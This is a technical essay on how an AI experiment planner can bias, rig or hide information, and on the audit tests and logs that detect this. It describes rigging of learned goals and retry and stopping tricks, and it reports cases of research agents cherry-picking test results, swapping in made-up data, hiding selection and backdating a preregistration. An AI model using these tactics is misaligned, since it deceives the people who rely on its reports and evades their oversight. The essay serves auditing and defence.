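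In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained agents on several rewards of this kind in three simulated environments. One had two rooms, with moving particles that the agent could freeze by tagging them. Another was a shooting game with approaching monsters. The main reward favoured a world that stays the same, with a bonus for uncertainty to encourage exploration. Agents trained on it learned the sterilising trick by trial and error, seeking out and freezing the particles in the first environment and finding and shooting the monsters in the second. Agents rewarded only for certainty about the current state also shot monsters, though less successfully.

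Their results with information rewards are more mixed. An agent rewarded for information about the current state mostly watched. In the shooting game, it kept a nearby monster in the centre of its view because the monster's random movements were hard to predict. However, Rhinehart and colleagues point out that such an agent may cause chaotic events that it only partly understands, and so gain information while becoming less certain. The coin toss has the same effect on a culture. In the third environment, agents with a combined reward for information and stability tended to pin a bouncing box against a wall without using the action that would freeze it. The suggested explanation is that a box that can still move a little keeps supplying information.

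None of this was a failure in that work, which aimed to build agents that take control of their surroundings, but it would be a failure in a planner whose job is to find something out. Rhinehart and colleagues also warn that agents seeking a stable world might trap or destroy living things if deployed without safeguards. They keep information about the state separate from information about the parameters of the agent's world model, and use the latter only to train that model. Information about parameters is closer to what a campaign needs, provided the parameters describe fixed rules.

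The planner in *Active Perception with Initial-State Uncertainty* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2024) minimises H(S₀ | Y), the uncertainty that remains about the system's initial state S₀ after all the observations Y. It can choose which sensors to use but can't act on the system, so it can't change the answer. Even a planner that could act on the system couldn't change the answer if θ were fixed as the initial state, because no action can change the past.

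Switching to the initial state requires care in defining the reward. Shi and colleagues prove that no running reward based only on the current belief adds up to the right total. In their counterexample, the initial state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the first observation reveals which. The reward should be one bit for that observation and zero for the next, which reveals nothing more. But the belief is the same after both observations, so a reward based only on the belief would also be the same. Rewarding the change in belief solves this, as does giving a single reward at the end. These are the two methods campaign planners already use.

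### Experiments that create what they study

A strict reading of the test might seem to forbid much of experimental science. In a randomised trial, doctors toss a coin to decide which patients get a drug and then study the differences they created, which looks much like contaminating cultures by coin toss.

The trial passes because its θ is what Heckerman and Shachter call a mapping variable, which records how one thing depends on another. For a patient and a treatment it has four possible values: the treatment helps, it hurts, the patient recovers with or without it, or the patient recovers in neither case. Recovery is responsive to the coin toss, meaning the toss can change it, but the mapping variable is not. Heckerman and Shachter prove more generally that if a set of variables are the causes of an outcome with respect to a decision, the way the outcome depends on them is unresponsive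 to that decision.

Nobody can observe a mapping variable directly in one patient, because the patient can't both take the drug and not take it. The trial instead estimates an average, which is the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it. This difference equals the share of patients the drug helps minus the share it hurts. It applies to a particular group of patients, so the trial also has to specify its population.

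The intervention must also affect the outcome only through the treatment. Heckerman and Shachter imagine a physician who pays a patient to take a drug. A small payment probably affects recovery only by getting the patient to take the drug. A large one might also let the patient buy better health care, which could itself affect recovery, and the trial would then no longer isolate the drug's effect.

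Suppose the lab wants to know how often the plate reader makes mistakes. A sensible experiment is to take a batch of clean cultures, toss a coin for each, contaminate the culture if the coin lands heads, and record the reader's result. The planner does almost the same thing as in the coin-flip trick, but θ is now the reader's error rate, which the tosses don't affect, so the step passes. The question therefore has to be specified before the test can be used to classify an action.

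Engineers create variation for the same reason. Cheng and colleagues apply their method to the safety of a ship rolling in random waves. Each candidate experiment is a group of waves with a chosen length and peak height, and they use θ to predict how much of the time the ship would roll past a dangerous angle. Making a model ship roll violently in a basin greatly changes its current angle, but it doesn't change how that kind of ship responds to waves unless the experiment damages the model.

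Physicists go further and produce effects that nobody has seen before. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *The creation of phenomena* (1983) that scientists often create the phenomena that later become central to theory, rather than discovering them in nature and then explaining them, as the traditional account holds. In a later book review, Hacking (1990) traced a similar idea to James Clerk Maxwell, who described how an experimenter isolates apparatus from "disturbing agents" and produces effects that do not occur in nature until someone separates them out.

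In 1879, for example, Edwin Hall passed a current through a conductor in a steady magnetic field at right angles to the current, and found a voltage across the conductor, perpendicular to both. If θ is "is there a voltage across this conductor?", Hall made the answer yes by switching on the apparatus. But if θ is "does a current crossing a magnetic field produce a voltage at right angles to both?", his apparatus had no influence on the answer. Earlier experiments support this reading, since their results differed from Hall's although the law was presumably the same. According to *Discovery of Hall effect*, Henry Rowland had already tried an almost identical arrangement without success, and a standard textbook of 1872 described a similar experiment meant to show that no such effect existed.

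A planner can't excuse every step by calling θ a law. It could reword its question as "does sterilising a culture leave it clean?", which passes the test, but the expected gain is close to zero because everyone already knew the answer. Rewording the question as a law helps a planner only when the lab doesn't already know the law. The planner has then found something worth asking about, although perhaps not what the lab wanted to know.

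### When intervening changes the disposition

The test is harder to apply when θ is a disposition that can change. Suppose a clinic wants to know which of two diets a patient would rather follow, and the planner sends her a persuasive leaflet before asking. The leaflet makes her answer firm and easy to predict, and the uncertainty about her present preference almost disappears, much as the uncertainty did when the planner sterilised the culture.

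*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a closely related problem, in which an AI system learns its goal from people while already pursuing it. In the paper's example, a child decides between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor by asking one parent. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either one reveals it, but if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the answer. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable when the goal depends only on the environment, which corresponds closely to θ being unresponsive.

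They also define a weaker property, unriggability, which requires only that the agent's actions leave the expected result unchanged. If the parents' answers are unknown, independent and equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor", the child expects the same thing from either parent, although the actual answer may depend on which parent is asked. The weaker property isn't always enough. For example, an agent might be about to play chess, with a coin toss deciding which colour it plays and a reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards for a white win and a black win. Each reward is still equally likely, but the agent now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier. A check on average beliefs would miss this, just as it missed the planner that replaced the culture.

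There are several ways to restore a stable θ for the clinic. One is to ask what the patient preferred before the leaflet. Another is to use what Armstrong and colleagues call a counterfactual method, which can make any learning process uninfluenceable. θ would then be what the patient would have preferred if the planner had kept to some fixed default, such as sending nothing. A third is to ask how leaflets of this kind change people's choices, which makes θ a mapping variable.

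All of these have drawbacks. Even a neutral interview may shape what a patient wants, and telling her what the planner predicts she will choose may do the same, so her later answers are imperfect evidence of her earlier preference. The counterfactual version needs a comparison with people the planner left alone. The question about leaflets is legitimate research if the participants agree to it, but the answer doesn't tell a clinic what this patient wanted. If she had no preference before anyone asked her, the clinic is helping her make a decision, and a score for discovering her preference makes little sense.

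Biologists have a practical check that psychologists lack, because they can freeze a sample of what they are studying. Richard Lenski's experiment on evolving *E. coli*, which began in 1988 and has passed 73,000 generations, relies on reviving frozen bacteria and comparing them with their descendants. A lab that freezes part of a culture before doing anything else can still test the original disposition later. Freezing is itself a preparatory step, and here it helps keep the question unchanged. The lab could also study evolution itself, by asking how quickly resistance spreads at a given dose of an antibiotic. The evolving culture would then be a means of answering that question, like the patients in a trial.

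Sometimes a lab has to find out by experiment whether θ is responsive. When bacteria meet a virus that kills most of them, the survivors might have become resistant because of the exposure, or been resistant already. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many separate cultures, exposed each to a virus, and counted the survivors. If exposure caused the resistance, the counts should differ only by ordinary chance. If resistance came from mutations during earlier growth, a few cultures in which a mutation happened early should contain far more survivors than the rest. The counts varied enormously, which indicated that the resistance was there before the exposure. A lab could therefore use the virus to count resistant cells without creating them.

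### Revising the question, or letting the planner pick it

The question often changes during good research. Halfway through a campaign, the lab may decide that it needs to know which organism was in the culture, not just whether there was one. It can change the question honestly by closing the old campaign and opening a new one. The new prior is what the lab believes about the new θ at that point, given all the data so far, and the lab again fixes the date and the population. Bits gained before the change still count toward the old question.

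The difficulty is that a planner scored in bits has an interest in which revision the lab makes. Cheng and colleagues show this with an inequality. Let Z be a quantity that can be calculated from θ, such as the fraction of time the ship spends at a dangerous angle. For any experiment,

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(θ; Y)

so narrowing a question to the part that matters never raises the score, whereas widening it can. Suppose the culture is clean or contaminated at even odds and, if contaminated, is equally likely to contain any of four species. Asking only whether it is contaminated offers 1 bit. Asking for the species as well offers 2. The planner could double its possible score by persuading the lab to care about species.

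The people who set the question should therefore decide on any revision, and the planner should get no credit for the new question while it works on the old one. Ending its score at the revision would give the planner the opposite incentive, to avoid results showing that the question was a poor one. In principle, the lab could remove both incentives by crediting the planner, at the revision, with what it still expected to gain from the old question. This works only if the planner's expectation is honest and accurate.

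The test is much weaker if the planner chooses the question from the outset, because it can always find a θ that its preferred action doesn't affect. The planner also has little reason to choose an important question. In an experiment with agents rewarded for curiosity, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Even an agent with a perfect model of the world gets an expected reward equal to the entropy of truly random events, so it seeks out the most random ones. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes noise already present from noise the agent causes, for instance by pressing a button on the remote. A planner that tosses coins in order to observe them creates the second kind.

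Rewarding information about fixed rules helps considerably. *AIXIjs* (2017) placed several agents next to a tile that produced random noise. Two agents that sought high-entropy observations stopped exploring and watched the tile indefinitely. An agent rewarded for changes in its beliefs about which environment it was in ignored the tile and explored normally, because the noise gave it no information about the environment. But the designers had decided in advance what there was to learn. A planner free to define θ could define it as the tile's next thousand random outputs, dated and specified in full. If each output had two equally likely values, the planner would collect one bit for each output it watched. This definition would satisfy the causal test as long as the planner didn't influence the noise.

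An AI system can still suggest questions, as the one at Chalmers does for yeast. Someone else then has to judge whether a suggestion is worth pursuing and settle its wording before the planner takes the first step.

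## Checking that a step does not bias what the data say

Repeating unwelcome readings misleads the updater without changing the question. To detect this, a test has to compare the updater's belief before the step with what the updater will believe, on average, after it.

### Why the average belief should stay put

Suppose the updater knows how the data come about. Each possible result y leads to its own posterior, and averaging those posteriors, weighted by how often each result occurs, gives back the prior:

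Σ p(θ | y, d) p(y | d) = Σ p(θ, y | d)

= p(θ | d) = p(θ)

The sums run over all possible data. The first line is the definition of conditional probability. The second sums over the data and then uses the standard assumption that the choice of design by itself gives no information about θ. So a lab that expects tomorrow's reading to make it more confident that a culture is clean should already be more confident today.

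The proof does not restrict what the planner does. The planner may use a noisy instrument, stop early, or choose each reading based on the last one. The equality holds for the whole campaign because it holds at each step.

An updater's expected posterior can differ from its prior when the updater has the wrong model of how the data arise. Let q(θ | y) be the posterior such an updater reaches from data y. The expected-posterior test compares Σ_y q(θ | y) p(y | d) with the prior p(θ), where p(y | d) is the actual probability that the updater receives y given d. If the two differ, the step steers the updater, and the difference measures by how much.

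The planner may also know something that the updater doesn't. If it has already looked at the culture under a microscope, its choice of instrument may depend on what it saw, in which case p(θ | d) no longer equals p(θ). An updater that knows about the microscope can treat the choice as data. The average posterior then equals the prior again, provided the average is taken over the choices as well as the readings.

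### One retry rule and two updaters

The uncalibrated plate reader has an error of 0.30, and a culture is equally likely to have arrived clean or contaminated. As before, the planner reports a first reading of "clean" but replaces a first reading of "contaminated" with the result of a second reading.

A clean culture is now reported as "clean" with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, and a contaminated one with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. Overall, 71% of reports are "clean". Someone who thinks there was only one reading will assign a probability of 0.7 to the culture being clean after a "clean" report, and 0.3 after a "contaminated" one. The average of these probabilities, weighted by how often each report occurs, is 0.71 × 0.7 + 0.29 × 0.3 = 0.584. The step fails the test because this average differs from the 0.5 they assigned before the report.

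For an updater who knows the rule, "clean" is weak evidence and raises the belief only to 0.641, while "contaminated" means that the culture failed twice and lowers the belief to 0.155. The average belief is exactly 0.5. This updater gains 0.151 bits, more than the 0.119 bits from a single reading, although the rule uses one and a half readings on average. The same actions at the bench are therefore sound design if the planner has told the updater the rule, and manipulation if it has not.

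Allowing more retries makes the bias worse and eventually destroys the information too:

| Most readings allowed | Unaware updater's average belief in "clean" | Information gained by an updater who knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.119 bits |
| 2 | 0.584 | 0.151 bits |
| 3 | 0.626 | 0.138 bits |
| No limit | 0.700 | 0 bits |

With no limit on the number of readings, every report is eventually "clean", so someone who knows the rule learns nothing from it. Including the discarded readings would help. With at most two readings, the full log provides 0.169 bits of information, compared with 0.151 for the final report alone.

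If the lab starts at even odds, a planner scored on the updater's stated certainty has no reason to use the retry rule, because an updater unaware of the rule ends up 70% sure of one answer or the other whichever report arrives. The planner does have a reason if the lab starts out 80% sure that the culture is clean. A single honest reading then lowers the updater's stated uncertainty by 0.077 bits on average. Under the retry rule, the unaware updater's stated uncertainty falls by an average of 0.180 bits, and the average belief in "clean" rises from 0.8 to 0.857. The reports are worth only 0.109 bits, the amount an updater who knew the rule would gain. A score based on stated certainty credits the planner with the other 0.071 bits for misleading the unaware updater.

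### Screening the cultures first

Selection can also happen before anything is measured. Suppose a lab receives 1,000 tubes, of which 30% are contaminated, and has a perfect but expensive assay. Assaying a random tube yields 0.881 bits, which is the full uncertainty about whether it is contaminated. The planner adds a cheap pre-screen and assays only the tubes that pass it, which are 90% of the contaminated tubes and 30% of the clean ones.

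That leaves 270 contaminated tubes and 210 clean ones. The odds are now close to even, so the assay yields 0.989 bits of information per tube. It also finds contamination in 56% of the tubes it tests. Each result is correct, but anyone who treats the tested tubes as a random sample will estimate a contamination rate nearly twice the true one.

A lab that recorded the screen can correct this bias. Dividing each group by its pass rate gives 270 / 0.9 = 300 contaminated tubes and 210 / 0.3 = 700 clean ones, which recovers the true 30%. But the correction requires accurate pass rates. If the screen had passed only 20% of the clean tubes, 140 would have remained, and a lab that still used 30% would get a corrected rate of 39%.

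Whether the lab needs to correct for the screen depends on θ, the quantity it wants to know. The verdicts need no adjustment if the lab wants to know which of the 480 assayed tubes are contaminated, but the unadjusted figure is badly wrong as an estimate of the supplier's contamination rate. About 30 of the 520 rejected tubes are also contaminated, which matters to anyone who plans to use them.

### Stopping when the answer looks right

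A planner might instead report every reading honestly but keep collecting data until the updater believes what the planner wants. Statisticians call this reasoning to a foregone conclusion. If the updater has the right model, the expected-posterior equality limits how often this can succeed. Suppose the updater's belief starts at p and the planner stops as soon as it reaches q. The average final belief must equal p, and the successful runs contribute at least q times their probability to that average, so the chance of success is at most p/q. Starting from even odds, the planner has at most about a 53% chance of bringing the updater to 95% certainty, however long it continues.

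With the noisy plate reader, an updater needs four more "clean" readings than "contaminated" ones to be more than 95% sure that the culture is clean. If the culture is clean, the readings will eventually reach that lead. If it is contaminated, the chance that they ever will is (0.3/0.7)⁴, or about 3.4%. An updater who stops at that lead is 96.7% sure that the culture is clean, and is right in exactly that share of cases.

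Someone who updates their beliefs after seeing every reading in order doesn't need to know the stopping rule, because the rule depends only on readings they have already seen. Someone who sees only a final summary does need to know it, as does anyone who uses an ordinary significance test, because the test's error rate assumes a sample size fixed in advance. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* lists extending a running experiment after seeing its results among the practices that inflate false positives.

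The p/q limit also requires a prior whose probabilities add up to one. Some analysts instead use a flat "improper" prior, which spreads belief evenly over all real numbers. If the measurements are normally distributed and the true effect is exactly zero, a planner willing to keep measuring can then bring the stated probability that the effect is positive as close to one as it likes. An auditor should therefore check which prior the updater uses before relying on the limit.

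### Honest results from a chosen experiment

The equality constrains only the average, so a planner with a stake in the outcome still has many ways to influence it. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a sender who chooses an experiment and must truthfully report its result to a receiver, who knows exactly how the experiment works. In their example, a prosecutor who wants convictions chooses the investigation. The judge initially thinks the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and convicts if the probability reaches 0.5.

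An investigation that always reveals whether the defendant is guilty leads to conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then sees incriminating evidence 60% of the time, and each time her belief that the defendant is guilty rises to 0.5 and she convicts. The other 40% of the time, she knows that the defendant is innocent. Her average belief is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before the investigation, so the investigation passes the test. But it doubles the conviction rate, and half of those convicted are innocent.

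Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this freedom is general. For any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, there is an experiment that produces it. The sender can always gain if the receiver would not otherwise take the sender's preferred action and small changes in belief would not change the receiver's action. The prosecutor exploits the judge's threshold by raising her belief just to it in as many cases as possible.

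The prosecutor's investigation yields only 0.281 bits, against 0.881 for one that settles the matter, so a planner scored only on information about θ would not choose it if both required the same resources. The danger comes from a planner that also gains from what the updater does next, such as one that gets the use of an incubator whenever the lab discards a culture. Checking whether a planner has passed up a more informative experiment needs a different test, because that problem is lost information.

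### When the planner is also the updater

Armstrong and colleagues define unriggability for an AI system that learns its own goal. Their definition applies the equality from the expected-posterior test to goals instead of beliefs, so the expected goal stays constant, on average, from one step to the next.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the goal it expects to learn, and uninfluenceable if the goal it learns depends only on facts about the world. "Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" proves that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected goal, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. It also proves that if a process is riggable, its goals can always be relabelled so that the best policy accepts a result certain to be worse by every goal the agent might learn. The agent accepts the worse result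 because doing so pushes the learning in its preferred direction.

Their simulation of the child choosing a career illustrates this. On a small grid, money is worth 10 to a banker and a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, with a penalty of 0.1 per move. When the standard agent is certain that both parents would answer "doctor", it never asks them. It leaves its goal undecided, takes the money, and counts its score as 4.9. Under the goal it knows it would have learned by asking, its score is −0.1. An agent whose goal depends on what a parent would have said under a fixed default fetches the stethoscope and scores 0.9. A laboratory planner that is rewarded whenever a culture counts as clean has a similar reason to leave suspicious cultures unread.

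A planner that only wants to learn and has the right model can't mislead itself with the retry rule, because it knows that it retried. But AI agents often keep only summaries of their work. An agent that forgets its discarded attempts and later reads its own summary is like the unaware updater, with an average belief of 0.584.

Language models don't necessarily update their beliefs as the proof requires. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses the expected-posterior test to measure whether they do. It records a model's belief when it first answers and again after extended reasoning or new evidence, then uses linear regression to check whether the initial belief predicts the change, which it shouldn't if the model updates soundly. A positive score means that models initially leaning towards a claim tend to move further towards it, so their reasoning entrenches the belief whatever the evidence. A lab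 that lets a language model both plan and interpret a campaign could run this check first, on questions with nothing at stake.

### Wrong models and several updaters

A step can pass even when the updater's beliefs are inaccurate. Suppose the plate reader's error rate is 0.30 but the updater believes it is 0.05. If the culture is equally likely to be clean or contaminated, half the readings will be "clean" and half "contaminated", so the updater's belief that the culture is clean will be 0.95 half the time and 0.05 the other half. The average is 0.5 and the step passes because the overconfidence in each direction cancels out, yet the updater is 95% sure each time and right only 70% of the time. A calibration check catches this by testing whether the culture is clean in 95% of the cases where the updater was 95% sure it was.

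An unbiased step can also fail the test. If the lab believes that 10% of a supplier's tubes are contaminated and the true rate is 30%, a perfect assay of randomly chosen tubes will raise the lab's average belief that a tube is contaminated from 0.1 to 0.3. The belief changes because the lab has learned, not because anyone has steered it. This problem doesn't arise in a simulation run before the campaign, because the prior there is correct by construction. When an auditor applies the test to real results, a shift in average belief may come from a biased step or a bad prior, and the auditor can't tell which from the results alone.

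The answer also depends on whose belief the test uses, as the two updaters of the retry rule show, and on their priors. Suppose the lab is at even odds while a colleague is 80% sure that the culture is clean, and both know the reader's error rate. The lab expects one honest reading to lower the colleague's belief to 0.767 on average, while the colleague expects it to stay at 0.8 on average. People usually expect honest evidence to bring others closer to their own view, so a planner should calculate each updater's average with that updater's own prior to avoid counting ordinary disagreement as bias.

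When several people decide together, an experiment can leave everyone's beliefs unbiased and still make everyone worse off on average. For example, three labs might vote on whether to switch off a shared incubator for repairs. One lab will lose 3 units in ruined samples and the other two will gain 1 unit each, but nobody knows which lab will lose. Each expects to lose a third of a unit on average, so all three vote against the repair. If a planner that wants the repair runs a perfect experiment to reveal the losing lab, the other two will vote in favour, and the repair will always go ahead. Before the experiment, each lab would have preferred that nobody ran it, but no lab held a biased belief at any point, so a test for biased beliefs can't settle disputes of this kind.

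### What AI research systems select and leave out

Procedures similar to the retry rule appear in systems that already do research. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. In such projects, researchers train a model on one part of the data, tune it on a second, and keep a third part, the test set, for a single final check. Choosing among many models by their test scores has the same effect as repeating unwelcome readings, because the winning model's score is partly due to luck.

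Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects per system, each with five candidate experiments ranked from best to worst on every measure. They swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Each system's scoring mechanism then selected a winner ten times per project. A mechanism that did not use the test scores would have made the same choices as before the swap.

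| System | Candidate chosen | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst in training and validation | 0% | 49.0% |

Both systems also replaced data and did not always tell the reader. In 5 of 20 runs on a task with deliberately mislabelled examples, The AI Scientist v2 used a subset of the data or made up its own. Four of those runs reported accuracies of 97% or more, although the mislabelling should have limited accuracy on the original data to 70% or 80%. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous result on each of 20 benchmark datasets, 47.1% of the datasets it chose came from the easiest group, compared with 18.0% when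 it could not.

Luo and colleagues found that neither system trained on the test data, and neither seemed to choose a measure of success because it made the results look better. Agent Laboratory did tend to choose benchmarks by position, with 82.4% of its selections coming from the first four on the list, regardless of which benchmarks those were. The study tested only two systems, running on models that are now old, so its percentages are weak evidence about current agents. But any system designed to score its experiments after seeing the test results and report the winner will introduce selection bias, whatever model it runs on.

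Gunsilius and colleagues gave newer models data that contained no true effects and found that these models also selected which analyses to report. On real data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses they had run, but this did not restore valid error rates because they had also chosen which analyses to count after seeing the data.

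*Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents 15 open research problems each, and only 21 of the 135 submissions passed every integrity check. GPT-6-Astra produced 11 of those, and six of the nine agents produced none. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced 256 numerical claims in these submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run from the one the paper named.

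That kind of error can bias the reader as much as a hidden retry, even if it isn't deliberate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also describe a case that looks more deliberate, from InnovationEval, a 2026 case study by Owen. Agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this in passing or not at all, although their working notes showed they were aware of it. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

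The pattern is not universal. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents started with marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results, although 7 of 11 people asked beforehand had expected cherry-picking or a search for significance. Some collaborators thought the agents had settled on a negative result too early, which would also be a bias. The expected-posterior test applies equally to both biases, since a planner shifts the average belief whether it discards promising readings or disappointing ones. With only two case studies, it is hard to know how often agents err towards negative results.

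### A record that an auditor can use

Because a hidden retry and a declared one involve the same actions, an auditor needs to know both what was done and what the planner had committed to beforehand. A finished report rarely contains enough information. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether research projects contained particular faults, using sets in which half did. The model was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Even then, it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects, so its findings are better used to choose projects for closer examination than to conclude that a project is faulty.

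The log should include every run, including those that failed and those that the planner repeated or stopped early. Each entry needs a time, the settings, the raw result and the reason for anything left out. Ideally the instrument writes the log, since a planner that keeps its own can leave the first reading out of the log too. The report should link each number to the run that produced it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that only checking whether a number appears somewhere in the files accepts 87–95% of misattributed numbers. Their own checker, which also tests whether the surrounding text matches the source, was right about 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified less than a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were also traceable, so a claim it can't certify needs a human check and isn't evidence of misconduct.

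Rules for stopping and excluding data should be recorded before the first reading. A good exclusion rule does not depend on the result. A lab might discard any reading where a sensor detects an air bubble in the well, whether the reading was "clean" or "contaminated". If bubbles are equally common in both kinds of culture, this loses some data but introduces no bias. A rule written after the results are known can be tailored to exclude only the bubble readings that gave an unwanted result. The product-testing assistant in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* sometimes agreed to exclusions chosen after the fact, and its team now audits finished sessions for them and for searches across measures or time windows.

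Dates matter because a plan can be written after the result it claims to predict. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI agent ran the studies and registered their hypotheses, main outcomes and stopping rules in advance, with two exceptions. For one of them, the registration came a day after the agent had computed the result, in a document that said the registration came first. No reader could have detected this false statement from the wording, but the timestamps exposed it. The paper discloses this, and the document has been withdrawn.

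Even a genuine early date may not be enough when data are easy to regenerate. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that preregistration protects a study only if the data do not yet exist when the researchers commit to a plan. An AI planner could run a simulation, look at the output, register a hypothesis that matches it and run the simulation again. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) asks researchers to attest that data collection has not begun and encourages them to archive complete inputs and outputs, but notes that an attestation can't guarantee compliance. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) would require AI scientists to register their hypotheses in a machine-readable repository before any simulation or automated laboratory test. A simulation used to choose the hypothesis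 would then be recorded too, provided that the planner could not run it on an unlogged computer.

Before each run, the planner should also record how probable it thinks each result is and what the updater will conclude from it. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) comes close to this. Each paid experiment has a dated registration with rules for what will follow from every outcome, including unwelcome ones, and a ledger links each rule to the experiment's verdict. Two of the rules for unwelcome outcomes took effect, and the paper reports both.

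Stored predictions let an auditor run the expected-posterior test on actual campaigns. Under the retry rule, the planner's registered model might predict that half the reports will be "clean", while 71% of those on file are. The unaware updater's belief moves up or down by 0.2 with each campaign, so a single campaign would reveal almost nothing, but the average drift of 0.084 reaches twice its standard error after about 23. The drift would not prove that the planner was responsible, because the cultures might have been cleaner than the lab assumed.

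Random assignment separates those explanations. In some slots, chosen by a random number outside the planner's control, the lab takes one reading and reports it regardless of the result. If the cultures are cleaner than expected, "clean" will be unusually common in these slots too. If it is common only in the slots that the planner manages, the planner's choices are the cause. For the pre-screen, the lab would send 50 randomly chosen tubes straight to the assay. About 15 should be contaminated, compared with 28 of 50 tubes that had passed the screen, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Each random tube provides about 0.11 fewer bits of expected information than a screened one. The planner shouldn't learn which slots are random until the readings are in, or it could limit its retries to the other slots.

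Where a log shows what an agent chose but not what it would have chosen had the data looked different, software agents offer another option. Gunsilius and colleagues reset the agent and replay it on smaller samples drawn from the same data. Let u be the original p-value, the probability of a result at least as striking if there were no effect. Let a₁ be how often the agent picks the same analysis on samples where it looks at least as favourable, and a₀ how often it does so on the others. The corrected p-value is

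u a₁ / (u a₁ + (1 − u) a₀)

If the results don't influence the agent, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays at u. If u is 0.03 and the agent picks the analysis in 80% of favourable samples (a₁) but only 20% of the others (a₀), the corrected p-value is 0.11 and the finding is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate down to nearly the intended 5%. The replays reveal the selection rule that the agent never stated, so the reader can take it into account, as the updater who knows about the retry does.

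The method works only if the agent chooses the same analysis often enough to measure, its selectivity carries over from small samples to the full data, and nobody has adjusted the instructions after seeing results. A laboratory planner poses a further problem, because the lab cannot restore a used reagent or a sterilised culture. The lab can replay the planner's decisions on simulated readings, but only if its simulator represents the plate reader well. For anything the simulator gets wrong, the lab has to rely on the log and the random slots.

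## Checking that a step does not hide or destroy information

The prosecutor's investigation passed the expected-posterior test, yet it gave the judge less than a third of the information a full investigation would have provided. A laboratory planner can cause a similar loss by adding noise to a result, deleting it, or using up the sample. A test can detect this loss only if it compares what people can learn after a step with what they could have learned if the planner had acted differently.

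### Noise added to a reading

The calibrated plate reader makes an error with probability 0.05 and gains 0.714 bits at even odds. Suppose the planner passes its verdicts to the lab but reverses one in five at random. The lab then receives a wrong verdict with probability

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23

and gains only 0.222 bits. Anyone with the original verdicts could produce the noisy ones by reversing a fifth of them. Nobody can go the other way, because to get from an error of 0.23 back to 0.05 they would have to reverse verdicts with a probability of minus one third.

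Statisticians call the noisy version a garbling of the original. The Blackwell order ranks one experiment at least as high as another if the second is a garbling of the first. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) proved that, for questions with two possible answers, this ranking holds exactly when the first experiment is at least as good for every decision. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) state the theorem for any finite number of answers in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*. One half is easy to prove, because a person with the original data can always add the noise and then do whatever they would have done with the noisy data. The harder half is that if the second experiment is not a garbling of the first, the second is better for some decision.

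Bits alone can't provide this guarantee. Suppose a lab loses 10 units if it uses a contaminated culture and 1 unit if it throws away a clean one. At even odds and with no reading, it should throw the culture away, for an average loss of 0.5. The last two tests below are adapted from a pair that Rauh and colleagues use to show that some experiments can't be ranked:

| Test | Information at even odds | Lab's average loss |
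|---|---|---|
| No reading | 0 bits | 0.500 |
| Calibrated reader | 0.714 bits | 0.275 |
| Calibrated reader, one verdict in five reversed | 0.222 bits | 0.500 |
| Never misses contamination, but flags 10% of clean cultures | 0.758 bits | 0.050 |
| Never flags a clean culture, but misses 10% of contaminated ones | 0.758 bits | 0.500 |

The reversed verdicts still contain some information, but they are worthless to this lab because even a verdict of "clean" leaves too much risk. The last test is also worthless to the lab, although it provides more bits than the calibrated reader. A lab with the opposite losses would prefer the last test to the one above it. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* points out that a strictly better experiment in the Blackwell order always provides more bits, but an experiment that provides more bits need not be better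 in that order.

This affects ordinary preparation as well. A single calibrated reading with error 0.05 is better for every decision than two uncalibrated readings, which can make the lab at most 84% sure. If calibration left an error of 0.22 instead, the planner would still calibrate, because it would gain 0.240 bits from the one calibrated reading and 0.219 from two uncalibrated ones. But the lab could then never be more than 78% sure, so someone who acts only when at least 80% sure would have been better off with the two uncalibrated readings. The planner hasn't manipulated anyone, but whether it chose well depends on what the lab wants the answer for.

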